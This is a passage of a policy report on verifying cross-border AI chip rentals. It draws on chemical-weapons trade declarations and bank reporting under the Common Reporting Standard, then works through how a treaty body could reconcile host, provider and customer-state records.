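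Chip-hours would show the same mismatch if the provider recorded them when they were used and the customer recorded them when the invoice arrived. Counts of installed chips would disagree at only one year-end. If a host counts 5,000 chips on delivery in December and the customer state counts them when the customer gets access in February, the figures disagree at the end of the first year and agree at the end of the second.

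Late declarations also cause discrepancies, because the secretariat has only one side's figure to work with. Discrepancies seem to be less common in years when more states file on time. In 2018 and 2019, 83 and 91 percent of the states that filed annual declarations met the deadline, and the two sides' figures disagreed for 66 and 69 percent of the larger transfers. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 75 and 80 percent filed on time, and the figures disagreed for 70 to 74 percent of those transfers. Five years are too few to prove much, and even in 2019, the most punctual year, the figures for more than two thirds of the larger transfers did not match.

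### Transit states, free ports and the nationality of the trader

An exporter sometimes declares goods as destined for a country that they only passed through. Cloud rental could produce the same error when a customer rents chips through a reseller in another country. Australia might list Datasection's 10,000 chips in Sydney as used by Japan, because the Japanese company NowNaw signed for them. If China declared them as Tencent's and Japan declared nothing, the secretariat of a chip agreement would find two discrepancies of 10,000 chips, one between Australia and Japan and one between Australia and China.

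Goods can also move through a free port or free trade zone without the knowledge of the state that has jurisdiction over the zone. Colocation buildings would probably create a similar mismatch for AI chips, since a host state that relies on landlords' records could omit a foreign tenant's accelerators while the tenant's state includes them.

Traders can also make it unclear which country to declare as the source. If a German trader buys a chemical made in India and ships it from a warehouse in Belgium to France, French officials could plausibly name Germany, India or Belgium. Under OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008), they should name Belgium, the state that dispatched the goods. The place of production and the trader's nationality do not matter, because the declarations cover movements between territories.

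A customer state that worked from Nscale's invoices for Glomfjord might declare 2,304 chips rented from Britain, while Norway declared the same chips as used from abroad. An instruction to name the state where the chips are located would prevent this mismatch.

The OPCW defines an import or export as a physical movement from one state's territory, or a place under its control, to another's. Renting a chip abroad does not move it across a border, so neither government has a customs record of the rental. A compute agreement would therefore need to count a different event, such as the provider giving the customer access.

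### Missing laws and unexplained differences

A government needs a law to make its companies report. UK government guidance on declarations covers companies that imported or exported any Schedule 2 or 3 chemical. At the end of 2019, 119 of the convention's 193 members had reported laws covering all the initial measures it requires, and 33 had reported none, according to the OPCW. A state without a reporting law would probably declare too little, or nothing, while its trading partner declared the full amount.

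Customer states would probably have the same trouble with chips, and without customs records they would have nothing routine to fall back on.

The OPCW's reply form also has an option for states that have rechecked their figures and found no error. If both states choose it, the secretariat has two confirmed figures that still do not match.

### What the remedies achieved

The voluntary 2008 guidelines were meant to reduce the number of discrepancies by giving "import" and "export" a common meaning, which the terms had lacked, as the WTO explains. The OPCW secretariat added an annex on resolving discrepancies to the *Declarations Handbook* (2013) and expanded its advice in the *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022).

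The secretariat also writes to the states involved in each discrepancy, which then check their records and consult each other. It can send formal requests for clarification too, but OPCW (2012) warned that late national figures cause discrepancies and unnecessary requests. Secrecy complicates these exchanges, since 57 percent of the documents states sent in 2018 were classified. The secretariat therefore gives each discrepancy a reference number that two governments can use in correspondence without naming the chemical or the quantity. A similar number would let Australia and Japan discuss the Sydney chips without naming the customer in an email.

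Customs codes address the problem earlier, when the goods cross the border. The OPCW and the World Customs Organization gave 33 of the most traded chemicals their own international codes starting in January 2017, and planned to add 13 more in 2022. The codes help customs officers recognize the chemicals.

States have been slow to adopt electronic tools. In 2014 the secretariat introduced a secure channel for declarations, which can save several weeks compared with a diplomatic pouch. By the end of 2024, 66 states had registered users, and OPCW (2025) counted 43 that had used the channel for that year's declarations by the end of May 2025. In 2017 the secretariat began recording the causes states report for mismatches so that it could remove resolved cases from its letters.

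These remedies have not visibly reduced the mismatch. The mismatched share was 66 percent for 2017 and 70 percent for 2023, and OPCW (2025) lists resolving discrepancies among the key topics at a meeting of national authorities in November 2024. The remedies may still have helped, because the published counts seem to reflect declarations as states first submit them and so miss later corrections. The series also starts too late to show what the 2008 guidelines or the first customs codes achieved. But even after states correct their figures, the same causes can produce new discrepancies the following year.

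### Margins, dates and definitions for rented chips

Most of these discrepancies are probably innocent. It is unlikely that all 89 states were hiding chemical trade in 2023, and the known causes can produce many disagreements between honest governments. However, the annual reports do not break the discrepancies down by cause, so nobody can calculate the innocent share from them. A high rate of innocent errors would also make a single false declaration hard to notice among the 567 discrepancies.

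A compute agreement could avoid many of these mismatches by settling its definitions before the first exchange of data. Every state would need to use the same reporting date, unit and test for a customer's nationality, and to add up all its companies' rentals before applying any threshold. Officials would learn little from matching individual records without these common rules.

A fixed margin of 760 H100s would be less than 2 percent of a 45,000-chip flow, so one late delivery could exceed it. A margin of 5 percent would allow a difference of 2,250 on that flow. Either kind would leave room for cheating if it applied only to pairs of states. A customer state that rented chips in 20 countries could understate each figure by 760 and hide 15,200 H100s without exceeding the fixed margin with any host. The agreement would therefore also need to require a comparison of the customer state's total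 with the sum of the hosts' figures.

A difference above the margin should lead to questions before accusations. The OPCW's stronger grounds for suspicion have come from physical evidence. In 2021 it opened an inquiry into a warfare agent in storage containers at a plant that Syria had declared was never used to produce that agent. By the end of 2024 Syria had amended its original declaration 20 times, adding a production facility and four research sites. For chips, comparable evidence would be a cluster that inspectors found but no state had listed.

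## Bank reports on foreign account holders under the Common Reporting Standard

Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), a bank identifies customers who are tax residents of other countries and reports their accounts to its own government. That government passes the data to the customer's government, which can compare it with the customer's tax return. Two governments that disagree about a chemical shipment have no routine third-party record like this to consult. For rented accelerators, the cloud provider would be in the bank's position.

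The G20 group of large economies endorsed automatic exchange of bank account data in September 2013, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote the standard the next year. Until then, tax authorities mostly exchanged bank data on request, which helped only if an official already suspected someone. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) puts offshore financial wealth at 7 percent of world GDP and estimates that its owners used to hide more than 90 percent of it from tax authorities.

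Governments exchanged data on 171 million accounts worth almost €13 trillion in 2024. According to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances*, 116 countries and territories had started exchanging data and 13 more had committed to start by 2028. RegFollower reports that 15 tax authorities in Asia received data on 76 million accounts in 2025.

### One account, from the bank to the tax return

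Suppose a dentist who lives in Copenhagen has an account at a German bank. The bank asks her for a self-certification, a signed statement of where she is resident for tax. According to the *Controlling Person tax residency self-certification form* from ANAF, the Romanian tax agency, a bank with reason to think a statement is wrong should obtain either a valid one or a reasonable explanation with supporting documents. If the dentist claimed to live in Dubai but gave a Copenhagen address, the bank would presumably have to ask why.

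If a company holds the account, the bank must establish who controls the account, how the company earns its income, and where the company and its owners are tax residents (*Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, 2025). The standard calls a company "passive" if it mainly holds investments and "active" if it runs a business. According to *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026), a report always goes to the company's country of residence. For a passive company, reports also go to the countries where its ultimate owners live, but for an active one the bank need not look for the people behind it. Accounts of companies listed on a stock exchange are exempt.

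One account can therefore produce several reports. If a passive company in the British Virgin Islands had one owner in Denmark and another in Sweden, three tax authorities would receive a report on the same account. If each report gave the full balance of €3 million, the reports would add up to €9 million. Each tax authority still gets the information it needs about its own taxpayers, but the sum of all reports is a poor measure of offshore wealth. CIJ Europe's *Common reporting standard helps curb tax evasion* gives an OECD total of nearly $13 trillion for 2022 and an EU Tax Observatory estimate of $11 trillion for all household offshore wealth. The two figures use different definitions, and the OECD's also includes business accounts.

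German banks had until 31 July 2026 to report on 2025, and the final list had 118 participating jurisdictions, according to Orbitax's *Germany Publishes Final List of Jurisdictions for Exchange of Financial Account Information*. The dentist's entry would contain her name, address, date and place of birth, tax number, account number, balance and investment income. ProCredit Bank's *Self-Declaration CRS & FATCA* (2025), which the German bank gives its business customers, lists these fields. Customers also confirm on the form that their owners have agreed to waive bank secrecy.

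The German tax office then forwards the entry to Denmark. According to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025), every participant uses the same transmission system, and before a country may receive data, reviewers check how well it protects data. Countries with serious weaknesses must fix them to receive, or keep receiving, data. Curaçao has suspended its exchanges while it reviews its safeguards.

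The Danish tax authority tries to match each report to a person by tax number, name, birth date and address. It accepts a match if the tax numbers are identical or if a similarity score exceeds 99 percent. It can then compare the interest the bank reported for the dentist with the interest she declared. Danish tax returns are prefilled with data from domestic but not foreign banks, so she has to enter the German interest herself.

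### Effects on deposits and tax returns

Early studies had only totals to work with. O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019), in *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, used Bank for International Settlements data on how much the residents of each country held in banks in each financial center. Foreign deposits in these centers fell by 24 percent, or $410 billion, between 2008 and 2019. To separate the effect of the new rules from the general decline, they ran a panel regression, which compares many pairs of countries over time as each pair starts exchanging data. The start of automatic exchange was associated with a 22 percent fall in deposits, and exchange on request with a fall of about 10 percent in its early years.

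Deposits measure tax evasion only indirectly, because the data cover companies, governments and investment funds as well as households, and do not show whether a depositor had declared the money or where it went next.

Boas and colleagues could trace the money because the Danish authorities gave them the bank reports themselves, about 650,000 a year, linked to tax records for the whole population. They also had records of transfers into Denmark. To measure how much hidden money returned, they compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in tax havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, such as wages and fees. The two kinds of transfer moved in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After governments announced the standard in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150 percent relative to the others. Almost all of the increase came from the richest 1 percent.

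The table shows what happened to wealth that Danes held abroad in their own names and, by the study's estimate, would otherwise have hidden.

| Outcome | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brought back to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Left abroad but now declared | 6.0 | 20% |
| Undeclared but visible to auditors | 3.6 | 12% |
| Still out of reach | 7.3 | 24% |
| Total | 30.1 | 100% |

Boas and colleagues conclude that the standard closed about 70 percent of the gap between tax owed and tax paid on this wealth, with a plausible range of 56 to 95 percent. The total in the last row is the least certain figure because it is an estimate for a world without the standard. Boas and colleagues checked it against an older estimate based on global investment data, which gave 27.2 billion.

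Much of this response came before the first exchange of data, when evaders had several years to move their money. Companies that rent chips abroad could likewise use the time between the signing of an agreement and the first declaration to set up resellers.

Results from other countries are similar. Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* that French taxpayers reported markedly more foreign accounts and income after governments endorsed the system. Boas and colleagues cite studies of South Africa and Colombia that also found large improvements. Those findings are encouraging because *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, had warned that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports might benefit less.

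The OECD publication *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* credits tax transparency with at least €135 billion in extra revenue since 2009. Some of that revenue predates the CRS, so the figure is a poor measure of what automatic reporting achieved.

### Reports that never arrive or match nobody

In 2019 Denmark received 312,074 reports on accounts held by individuals and could match 68 percent of them to a taxpayer. Officials could not match any of the reports from about a quarter of the foreign banks. Nearly all of these were small banks that sent fewer than 50 reports a year.

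To find out how many reports were missing altogether, Boas and colleagues looked at 20,383 people who had moved money to or from their own foreign account in both 2019 and 2020. All of them must have had an account at the end of 2019, so a report should have existed for each. Only 48 percent had one that officials could match. If banks had reported everyone, the usual match rate would have produced 68 percent. The shortfall implies that banks failed to report about 30 percent of these people:

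(68 − 48) ÷ 68 ≈ 30%

Of every 100 known account holders, officials could match 48 to bank reports, banks had probably reported another 22 whom officials could not identify, and banks had not reported the other 30. The unreported accounts held an estimated 17 percent of the money, so they seem to have been smaller than average. People who move money openly through Danish banks may not be typical of those with foreign accounts, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

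Reports that do arrive can be wrong. Danish auditors examined 543 people whose foreign banks had reported more dividends and interest than they had declared. Among people with small and medium-sized gaps, about 80 percent had underreported their income. Among the 100 with the largest gaps, only about 45 percent had, and the other gaps came from errors in the bank reports or from income entered in the wrong place on the tax return. Scaled up to the whole population, the income that banks had misreported came to about 43 million kroner. Wrong amounts or currencies accounted for 40 percent of that sum, reports on people who had no such income for 22 percent, and reports on people who did not live in Denmark for 14 percent.

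In records of rented chips too, the largest mismatches might be clerical errors more often than the smaller ones.

### Shell companies, bought residence and the United States

Shell companies were the classic way to hide an account because the bank's records showed only the company's name. The CRS seems to have weakened this method without ending it. Holding companies held 46 percent of the household wealth in the reports that Denmark could match, and banks had identified their Danish owners. After 2012, transfers to Danes from tax-haven accounts owned by companies in other havens rose by about 500 percent relative to ordinary payments. However, the tax authority audited only 26 of the 4,619 holding companies and did not choose them at random.

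A customer can also change the tax residence given on the self-certification. Some countries sell residence or citizenship to investors. The bank may send a Dane's report to such a country if she buys residence there and declares it as her tax residence, even if she still lives in Copenhagen. A company that rents chips could likewise move its registered headquarters to a state with a generous allowance.

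Owners can also avoid reporting by moving their money. When tax havens signed agreements to exchange data on request, depositors shifted money between havens, according to a review of earlier research by Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023). The CRS leaves out some assets, such as real estate, and Boas and colleagues cite evidence that some owners switched from offshore financial assets to offshore property. In December 2025, 26 jurisdictions agreed to exchange data on foreign real estate, according to Accounting Times' *OECD welcomes international agreement to boost offshore real estate transparency* (2025). Most CRS participants also plan to cover electronic money from 2027.

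Switching from renting machines to buying answers from a model might be the chip equivalent of buying property, and an agreement would need revising if many customers switched.

The United States is the largest non-participant in the CRS. Its own system, under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, requires foreign banks to report on American customers or face a tax on payments they receive. Almost all banks have complied. In its agreements with some other governments, the United States acknowledges that it should send equivalent data in return and makes a political commitment to work towards that, but the OECD notes no date for it.

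Denmark does get some American data. In 2019, FATCA reports covered only 5,400 account holders but about a third of the foreign dividends and interest that banks reported to Denmark. They did not include account balances, which is like reporting chip-hours but not installed chips.

The absence of the United States would weaken an agreement on rented chips more than it weakens the CRS, because so many of the world's chips are in American data centers.

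### What a provider's file could contain

A cloud provider's billing records already contain much of the kind of information that a bank has to report. A yearly file could give the number of chips available to each foreign customer on 31 December, like an account balance, and the chip-hours used during the year, like interest. Reporting both would reveal some attempts to hide chip use. For example, a customer that gave up all 5,000 of its chips on 30 December and took them back in January would have a balance of zero but almost a full year of chip-hours.

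Know-your-customer checks would supply the customer's state. Matching should also be easier than for bank accounts, since it would involve a few hundred companies with registration numbers rather than hundreds of thousands of people with misspelled names. Small providers are likely to be the weak point, as small banks are in bank reporting.

The CRS rules on companies would need rewriting, though. Spring, the ByteDance subsidiary that rents the chips at Glomfjord, would probably count as an active company if its staff did real engineering work on them. The report would then go only to Singapore. Tencent's rentals would go unreported wherever it signed in its own name, because its shares trade on a stock exchange. Those exemptions make sense for finding individual tax evaders, but a chip agreement mainly concerns large operating companies.

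Resellers are harder to cover because the CRS follows ownership. It would miss Tencent renting through NowNaw, as would any test based on the parent company. Each reseller would have to report on its own customers, as a provider does.

The agreement would also have to say which government receives the file. Nscale could report Glomfjord to Norway or to its home government in Britain. If it reported to both and each forwarded the data, the customer state would receive two reports on the same 2,304 chips. Using only the host's file would avoid this and follow the CRS more closely, since banks report to the country they operate in.

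Confidentiality clauses like Datasection's would at first hinder reporting. As the German bank's form suggests, cloud providers could have customers agree to disclosure when they sign. Existing contracts would have to be amended or overridden by law.

### Whether rivals would send and use such files

Rival states exchange bank data. By the OECD's count, Norway sent reports to 89 partners in 2025, Britain to 88, Singapore to 86 and China to 81. The four states with a link to Glomfjord therefore already have the legal and technical means to exchange files on private customers. The arrangement can also break down. Russia sent data to 69 partners in 2021, and the OECD has no figures for it in any later year.

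Bank account reports are also less sensitive than records of rented chips would be. A foreign government learns little about national power from a list of bank accounts, but a list of clusters, with their size and users, could help it choose targets for spying or sabotage. American or British officials might be reluctant to give Beijing a full account of what Chinese companies rent and from whom, even though Beijing could demand the same information from the companies themselves.

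The receiving government relies on checks that it cannot make itself. As Boas and colleagues note, Denmark cannot easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore earns no tax from making its banks report properly. An OECD review in 2023 found that 36 percent of 101 jurisdictions fell short of full compliance. Countries that host rented chips would also often be enforcing reporting for other countries' benefit. Bank data flows unevenly between countries. Developing countries sent reports on accounts worth €440 billion in 2024 and received reports on €2.7 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026). For chips, Malaysia would mostly send reports and China would mostly receive them.

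Boas and colleagues suggest testing banks by having researchers deal with them as customers and seeing which banks send a report. The same test would work for cloud providers. Inspectors could rent enough chips through an ordinary company to pass the reporting threshold, then check whether the rental appeared in the provider's file. A provider that did not know which customers were inspectors would have a reason to report them all.

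The most serious difference is the customer state's motive. Denmark studies its bank reports because every undeclared account it finds brings in tax. If an agreement capped the number of chips a customer state's companies could use, the state would lose by finding more of them. It could leave awkward reports unmatched and blame poor identifiers, a plausible excuse given Denmark's experience. The motive to undercount would be weaker if the agreement only required states to exchange totals, though a government might still prefer to look less capable than it was.

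A host state might instead overstate foreign use. If its own ceiling counted chips by user, it could make room under it for its own companies by attributing some of their chips to foreigners. The provider's file would expose this only if someone other than the two governments could read it. An AI agreement would therefore probably have to send a copy of each file to a treaty body. The CRS never needed this because the receiving tax authority wanted accurate reports.

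## Matching host, provider and customer records step by step

Researchers began proposing bank-style customer records for cloud providers in 2023. They wanted to spot risky training runs, so the records they proposed would not give a count of a country's chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should require know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone buying a very large amount of computing power. They suggested a threshold near the amount used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could tell when a customer was nearing the threshold without looking at its code or data.

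Egan and Heim took the idea from banking, but noted its early problems there. For more than a decade, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and so did evasion by customers, who split large transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim warned that AI developers might split up their projects in the same way.

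In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that covered far more customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made US cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, the companies would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran identification programs, and to report certain transactions involving large AI models. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the proposal as "processing consultation". By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on AI models.

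Export controls now include some customer checks. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made case-by-case review of chip sales to China conditional on the buyer running "rigorous" checks on its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users. The November 2026 rule requires data centers to check who owns their customers.

The thresholds in the early proposals would have left out most rentals. Under the 2023 order, a provider would have reported a foreign customer's training run only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that this takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. A company from C with 5,000 such chips in H would need almost three years to reach the threshold, so its chips would not appear in any report.

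Later work proposes broader reporting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects recommendations that chip makers and sellers report transfers of chips and that cloud providers report how much computing developers use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that providers log all use under a verified identity and that regulators inspect the logs. The audits proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* come closest to a count. An auditor would work out each customer's computing power from the provider's allocation logs and invoices, check it against the accelerator-hours billed, and report twice a year.

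An agreement to count chips would also need a way to compare providers' figures with governments' declarations. No AI agreement has one, but most of the parts can be taken from the chemical and bank regimes.

### One line of a provider's file

Each line would cover one contract for one chip model at one site.

| Field | What it is for | Where the provider has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Identifies the host state | Equipment lists |
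| Chip model and number | Gives the size of the rental | Billing records |
| Serial numbers | Show whether two entries refer to the same chips | Equipment lists |
| Contract number | Links the provider's line to the customer's | Billing records |
| Start and end dates | Show whether the rental counts on the reporting date | Billing records |
| Reserved chip-hours | Show what the customer could have used | Billing records |
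| Used chip-hours | Show idle capacity | Billing records for hourly rentals; machine monitoring at some providers for dedicated clusters |
| Contracting entity | Names the company that signed | Billing records |
| Ultimate parent | Identifies the customer state | Only where the provider has checked |
| Resale allowed | Shows whether to look for another customer behind this one | The contract |

For Glomfjord, the contracting entity would be Spring and the ultimate parent ByteDance.

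Customers can fake much of the identity data, including names, billing addresses and internet addresses, but Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for them to alter billing data such as hardware type and hours used.

Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes directors, board members, the home addresses of beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company) and, where relevant, details of sublessors. Counting chips requires identifying the sublessors and the parent company's state, but not collecting home addresses. Leaving such details out would remove much of the privacy problem.

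### The procedure

A treaty body could match the records in seven steps.

1. Fix one reporting date, one unit and one test of a customer's nationality.
2. Build the host-by-customer table three times: from the hosts' declarations, from the providers' files and from the customer states' declarations.
3. Compare the three figures in each cell.
4. Apply a margin and set aside the cells that fall within it.
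5. Sort the remaining differences by likely cause.
6. Ask the two governments and the provider to explain them.
7. Inspect the site if a difference remains.

The first step might be to count every chip that a customer could use at the end of 31 December, by model, and assign it to the state of the customer's ultimate parent. The treaty body would convert models into H100e from a common list, so that all states used the same ratios. It would also need a rule for broken chips. Scher and colleagues would count them as working until the agency had certified their destruction, so that a host could not explain a shortfall by claiming that the missing chips had failed.

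For each line in the provider's file, the site determines the table row and the ultimate parent determines the column. Where a contract allows resale, the reseller files its own lines, and chips are counted only under the last customer in the chain. Otherwise, if a provider rented 3,000 chips to a reseller that then rented them to a start-up, the table would show 6,000.

### Tracing 5,000 missing chips

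Suppose host H reports that companies from customer state C rent 45,000 chips there. Provider records, including those of resellers, also show 45,000, but C declares 40,000. The table gives all the cross-border cells, with a margin of 5 percent of the host's figure.

| Rental | Host's figure | Providers' figure | Customer state's figure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's companies in H | 45,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 | 2,250 |
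| C's companies in P | 20,000 | 20,000 | 23,000 | 1,000 |
| P's companies in H | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 750 |
| Total | 80,000 | 80,000 | 78,000 | 4,000 |

Two of the three cells are outside their margins. An official who compared only the totals would miss this, because the totals differ by only 2,000, well within the margin.

H's inspectors counted 100,000 chips, of which H's companies use 40,000 and P's companies use 15,000. If C's figure were right, 5,000 of the chips in H would have no user. Those chips could be idle, but the inspectors' count shows that they exist.

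The surplus of 3,000 in P suggests that C has listed some chips under the wrong host. The treaty body sends C the contract numbers that appear in the providers' files for H but not in C's return for H. One of them appears in C's return for P. A company from C had rented 3,000 chips in H through a reseller registered in P, and had named P as the location because the invoices came from there. C moves the entry to its return for H, which raises its figure for H to 43,000 and lowers its figure for P to 20,000.

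The remaining difference of 2,000 is now within the margin, so an office short of time could stop here, but the start dates in the provider's file explain it. Another company from C got access to 2,000 chips in H on 20 December. The provider counted them on 31 December, but the company had reported to its government as of 30 November, the end of its accounting year.

Reserved chip-hours support this account. If C's companies had 43,000 chips all year and 2,000 more for the last 12 days, the provider's file should show about 377.3 million chip-hours:

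43,000 × 8,760 + 2,000 × 288 ≈ 377.3 million

If they had held all 45,000 chips from January, the total would be 394.2 million chip-hours. The difference is far too large to come from rounding, so the treaty body can check the date without sending anyone to H.

| C's declaration | As first filed | After moving the reseller's contract | After using the common date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in H | 40,000 | 43,000 | 45,000 |
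| Used in P | 23,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Used abroad | 63,000 | 63,000 | 65,000 |
| Used at home | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| C's user total | 263,000 | 263,000 | 265,000 |

Moving the reseller's contract corrects two cells without changing C's total, and correcting the date adds 2,000 to that total. The user totals of the three states now add up to 800,000 instead of 798,000. This matches the sum of the location totals, which did not change.

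### A dispute the records cannot settle

In another case, the figures for C's companies in H are again 45,000 from H, 45,000 from the providers and 40,000 from C, but the whole gap comes from one contract. A reseller registered in a state outside the agreement rents 5,000 chips in H, and on the provider's form it named a company from C as its customer. The company tells its government that it ended the arrangement in October. The reseller does not answer letters. The provider's logs show that someone was using the chips on 31 December through the reseller's account.

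An inspector could confirm that the 5,000 chips are in H and working, but could not tell who is logged in. The internet addresses in the provider's logs prove little because a customer can disguise them.

Several explanations fit the evidence. The company may have kept the chips and lied about it. The reseller may have found a new customer and left the old name on the form. H might even have encouraged the provider to accept a doubtful name to free room under its own ceiling.

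Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. That would work against a government, but here the silent party is a company that no member state controls. H could order the provider to close the reseller's account until the reseller answers, though this would not show who used the chips in December.

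The treaty body could publish C's user total as 260,000 to 265,000 and list the 5,000 chips as unassigned. The world stock would still be 800,000, so an agreement that only required states to exchange totals would still work despite the dispute. An agreement that set a ceiling might not. If C's limit were 262,000, whether C had broken the agreement would depend on how the 5,000 chips were assigned.

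An agreement with ceilings would therefore need a default rule for disputed chips. Counting them toward the state named on the form would let any reseller add to a rival state's total. Counting them toward the host state, H, seems better because H can refuse resellers that will not identify their customers.

### When three records are really two

A host without inspectors might base its declaration on customer lists it gets from the data centers. The treaty body would then receive the same data twice, once from the provider and once from the host government. If the provider had typed 45,000 instead of 40,000, both records would show 45,000, and C's correct figure would look wrong.

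Counting how many records support a figure is misleading unless the treaty body knows where each record came from. If two clerks work separately and each gets a figure wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred, and they will seldom record the same wrong number. If the second clerk copies the first, both will be wrong one time in ten, and their records will always match.

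Most hosts would probably fall in between. H can count 100,000 chips in its data centers without the providers' help, but it can't learn on its own that C's companies use 45,000 of them. There are therefore two separate records of the number of chips but only one of how they are split between users. In the first example, the reseller's invoices and the start dates settled the question, and H's agreement with the provider added nothing beyond H's physical count.

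The customer state's declaration can have the same defect. If C's companies add up the provider's invoices, all three figures come from one billing system, and even perfect agreement would show only that everyone had copied correctly. C would do better to ask its companies for evidence they produce themselves, such as bank payments or their engineers' log-ins.

Heim and colleagues' finding that billing data are hard to alter applies to customers, but a provider can cheat by deleting a line from its own file. An auditor who compared the file with the provider's revenue would still find payments with no matching customer. For 5,000 chips, those payments would come to about $70 million a year at the $1.60 per chip-hour in Tencent's reported deal with Oracle.

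### Checks from outside the provider

Chip makers' sales records do not depend on the provider. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and keeping a registry that follows it from the factory to the data center and then to its destruction. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest comparing such a registry with factory logs and customs papers. If a maker had sold a provider 60,000 chips for H and the provider's file listed 55,000, the treaty body would know to ask about the other 5,000.

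Sales records go out of date as soon as an owner moves or resells a chip. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, license applications and export filings have a similar limit because they show how much companies have shipped over time, not what a site holds today. Some data centers with a special US authorization must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and hosts could do the same at all large sites.

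Inspectors would not need to read all 45,000 serial numbers. They could draw a random sample from the provider's file and ask to see those chips. If one in 20 of the listed chips did not exist, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Inspectors should sample serial numbers from the provider's file and look for those chips in the racks. They should also choose racks at random and look for their chips' serial numbers in the file. The first test finds chips that are listed but missing from the racks, and the second finds chips that the provider left out.

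A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence by itself. US prosecutors allege that people affiliated with the server maker Supermicro smuggled servers to China and staged non-working replicas of them, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors check the identity of the people who receive them against names submitted beforehand, test whether the equipment runs and look for signs of tampering on the labels. It also suggests telling owners at short notice to send back particular chips, which they could not do with a replica. Sending back a rented chip would interrupt a customer's work, so inspectors would probably use this method sparingly.

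Power use gives a rough check on the chip count. At 1,450 watts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, 45,000 H100s need about 65 megawatts and 40,000 need about 58. A meter could distinguish the two counts if all the chips were H100s and all were busy, but a mixture of models can easily obscure the 7-megawatt difference. Idle chips also draw much less power, and Heim and colleagues note that power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

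None of these checks identifies the user, and the best outside evidence of who that is may come from people. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs and staff interviews as fairly simple methods with precedents, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A reseller's account manager would probably know who was using the disputed 5,000 chips.

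### Trade secrets and cost

Companies will object that the file reveals their plans. A competitor who learned that a laboratory had reserved 20,000 chips starting in March could guess when the laboratory would release its next model, and cloud providers could use each other's files to poach customers.

Governments could reveal less about individual companies by exchanging only totals for each customer state. H would tell C that C's companies rent 45,000 chips, without naming the companies. But a total can still reveal a company's rentals when there are few customers. If only two of C's companies rent in H, each can subtract its own chips from 45,000 to learn how many the other rents. Statistical offices often withhold figures for this reason, and a treaty body could do the same by publishing a total only if at least three companies contributed to it.

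Totals are also too coarse to trace a mismatch. In the example, the reseller's contract turned up only because someone could compare contract numbers. A trusted third party could hold the detailed lines and tell governments only which cells disagree. One candidate is an accredited private auditor, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests for export control, though no accreditation system exists yet. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to agree on one firm, but they might each accredit some and accept a result that two of them reached separately.

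Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power. To avoid a central file, providers could keep the detailed records. Auditors would visit them to match contract numbers, and leave with the corrected totals and a list of unexplained differences.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports criticism that KYC checks for cloud providers conflict with other rules, particularly on privacy. This criticism is strongest against schemes such as the 2024 proposal, which would have covered every foreign customer, including a student renting one server. Heim and colleagues note that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on information about companies. A file of companies that rent hundreds of chips would contain little personal data,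 especially if it left out their owners' names.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. They expect a scheme for computing power to cost much less, because it would cover few providers and customers, and the largest providers have the staff to run it.

The threshold could keep the burden on providers proportionate. A customer renting 760 H100s, the equivalent of the American limit, pays its provider about $10.7 million a year at $1.60 per chip-hour. An annual check of who owns the customer should cost a small fraction of this amount. The check would be a greater burden for small providers with one or two foreign clients and no compliance staff. A standard form would help them more than a higher threshold, which would also leave more chips unchecked.

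### Resellers, hidden parents and outside providers

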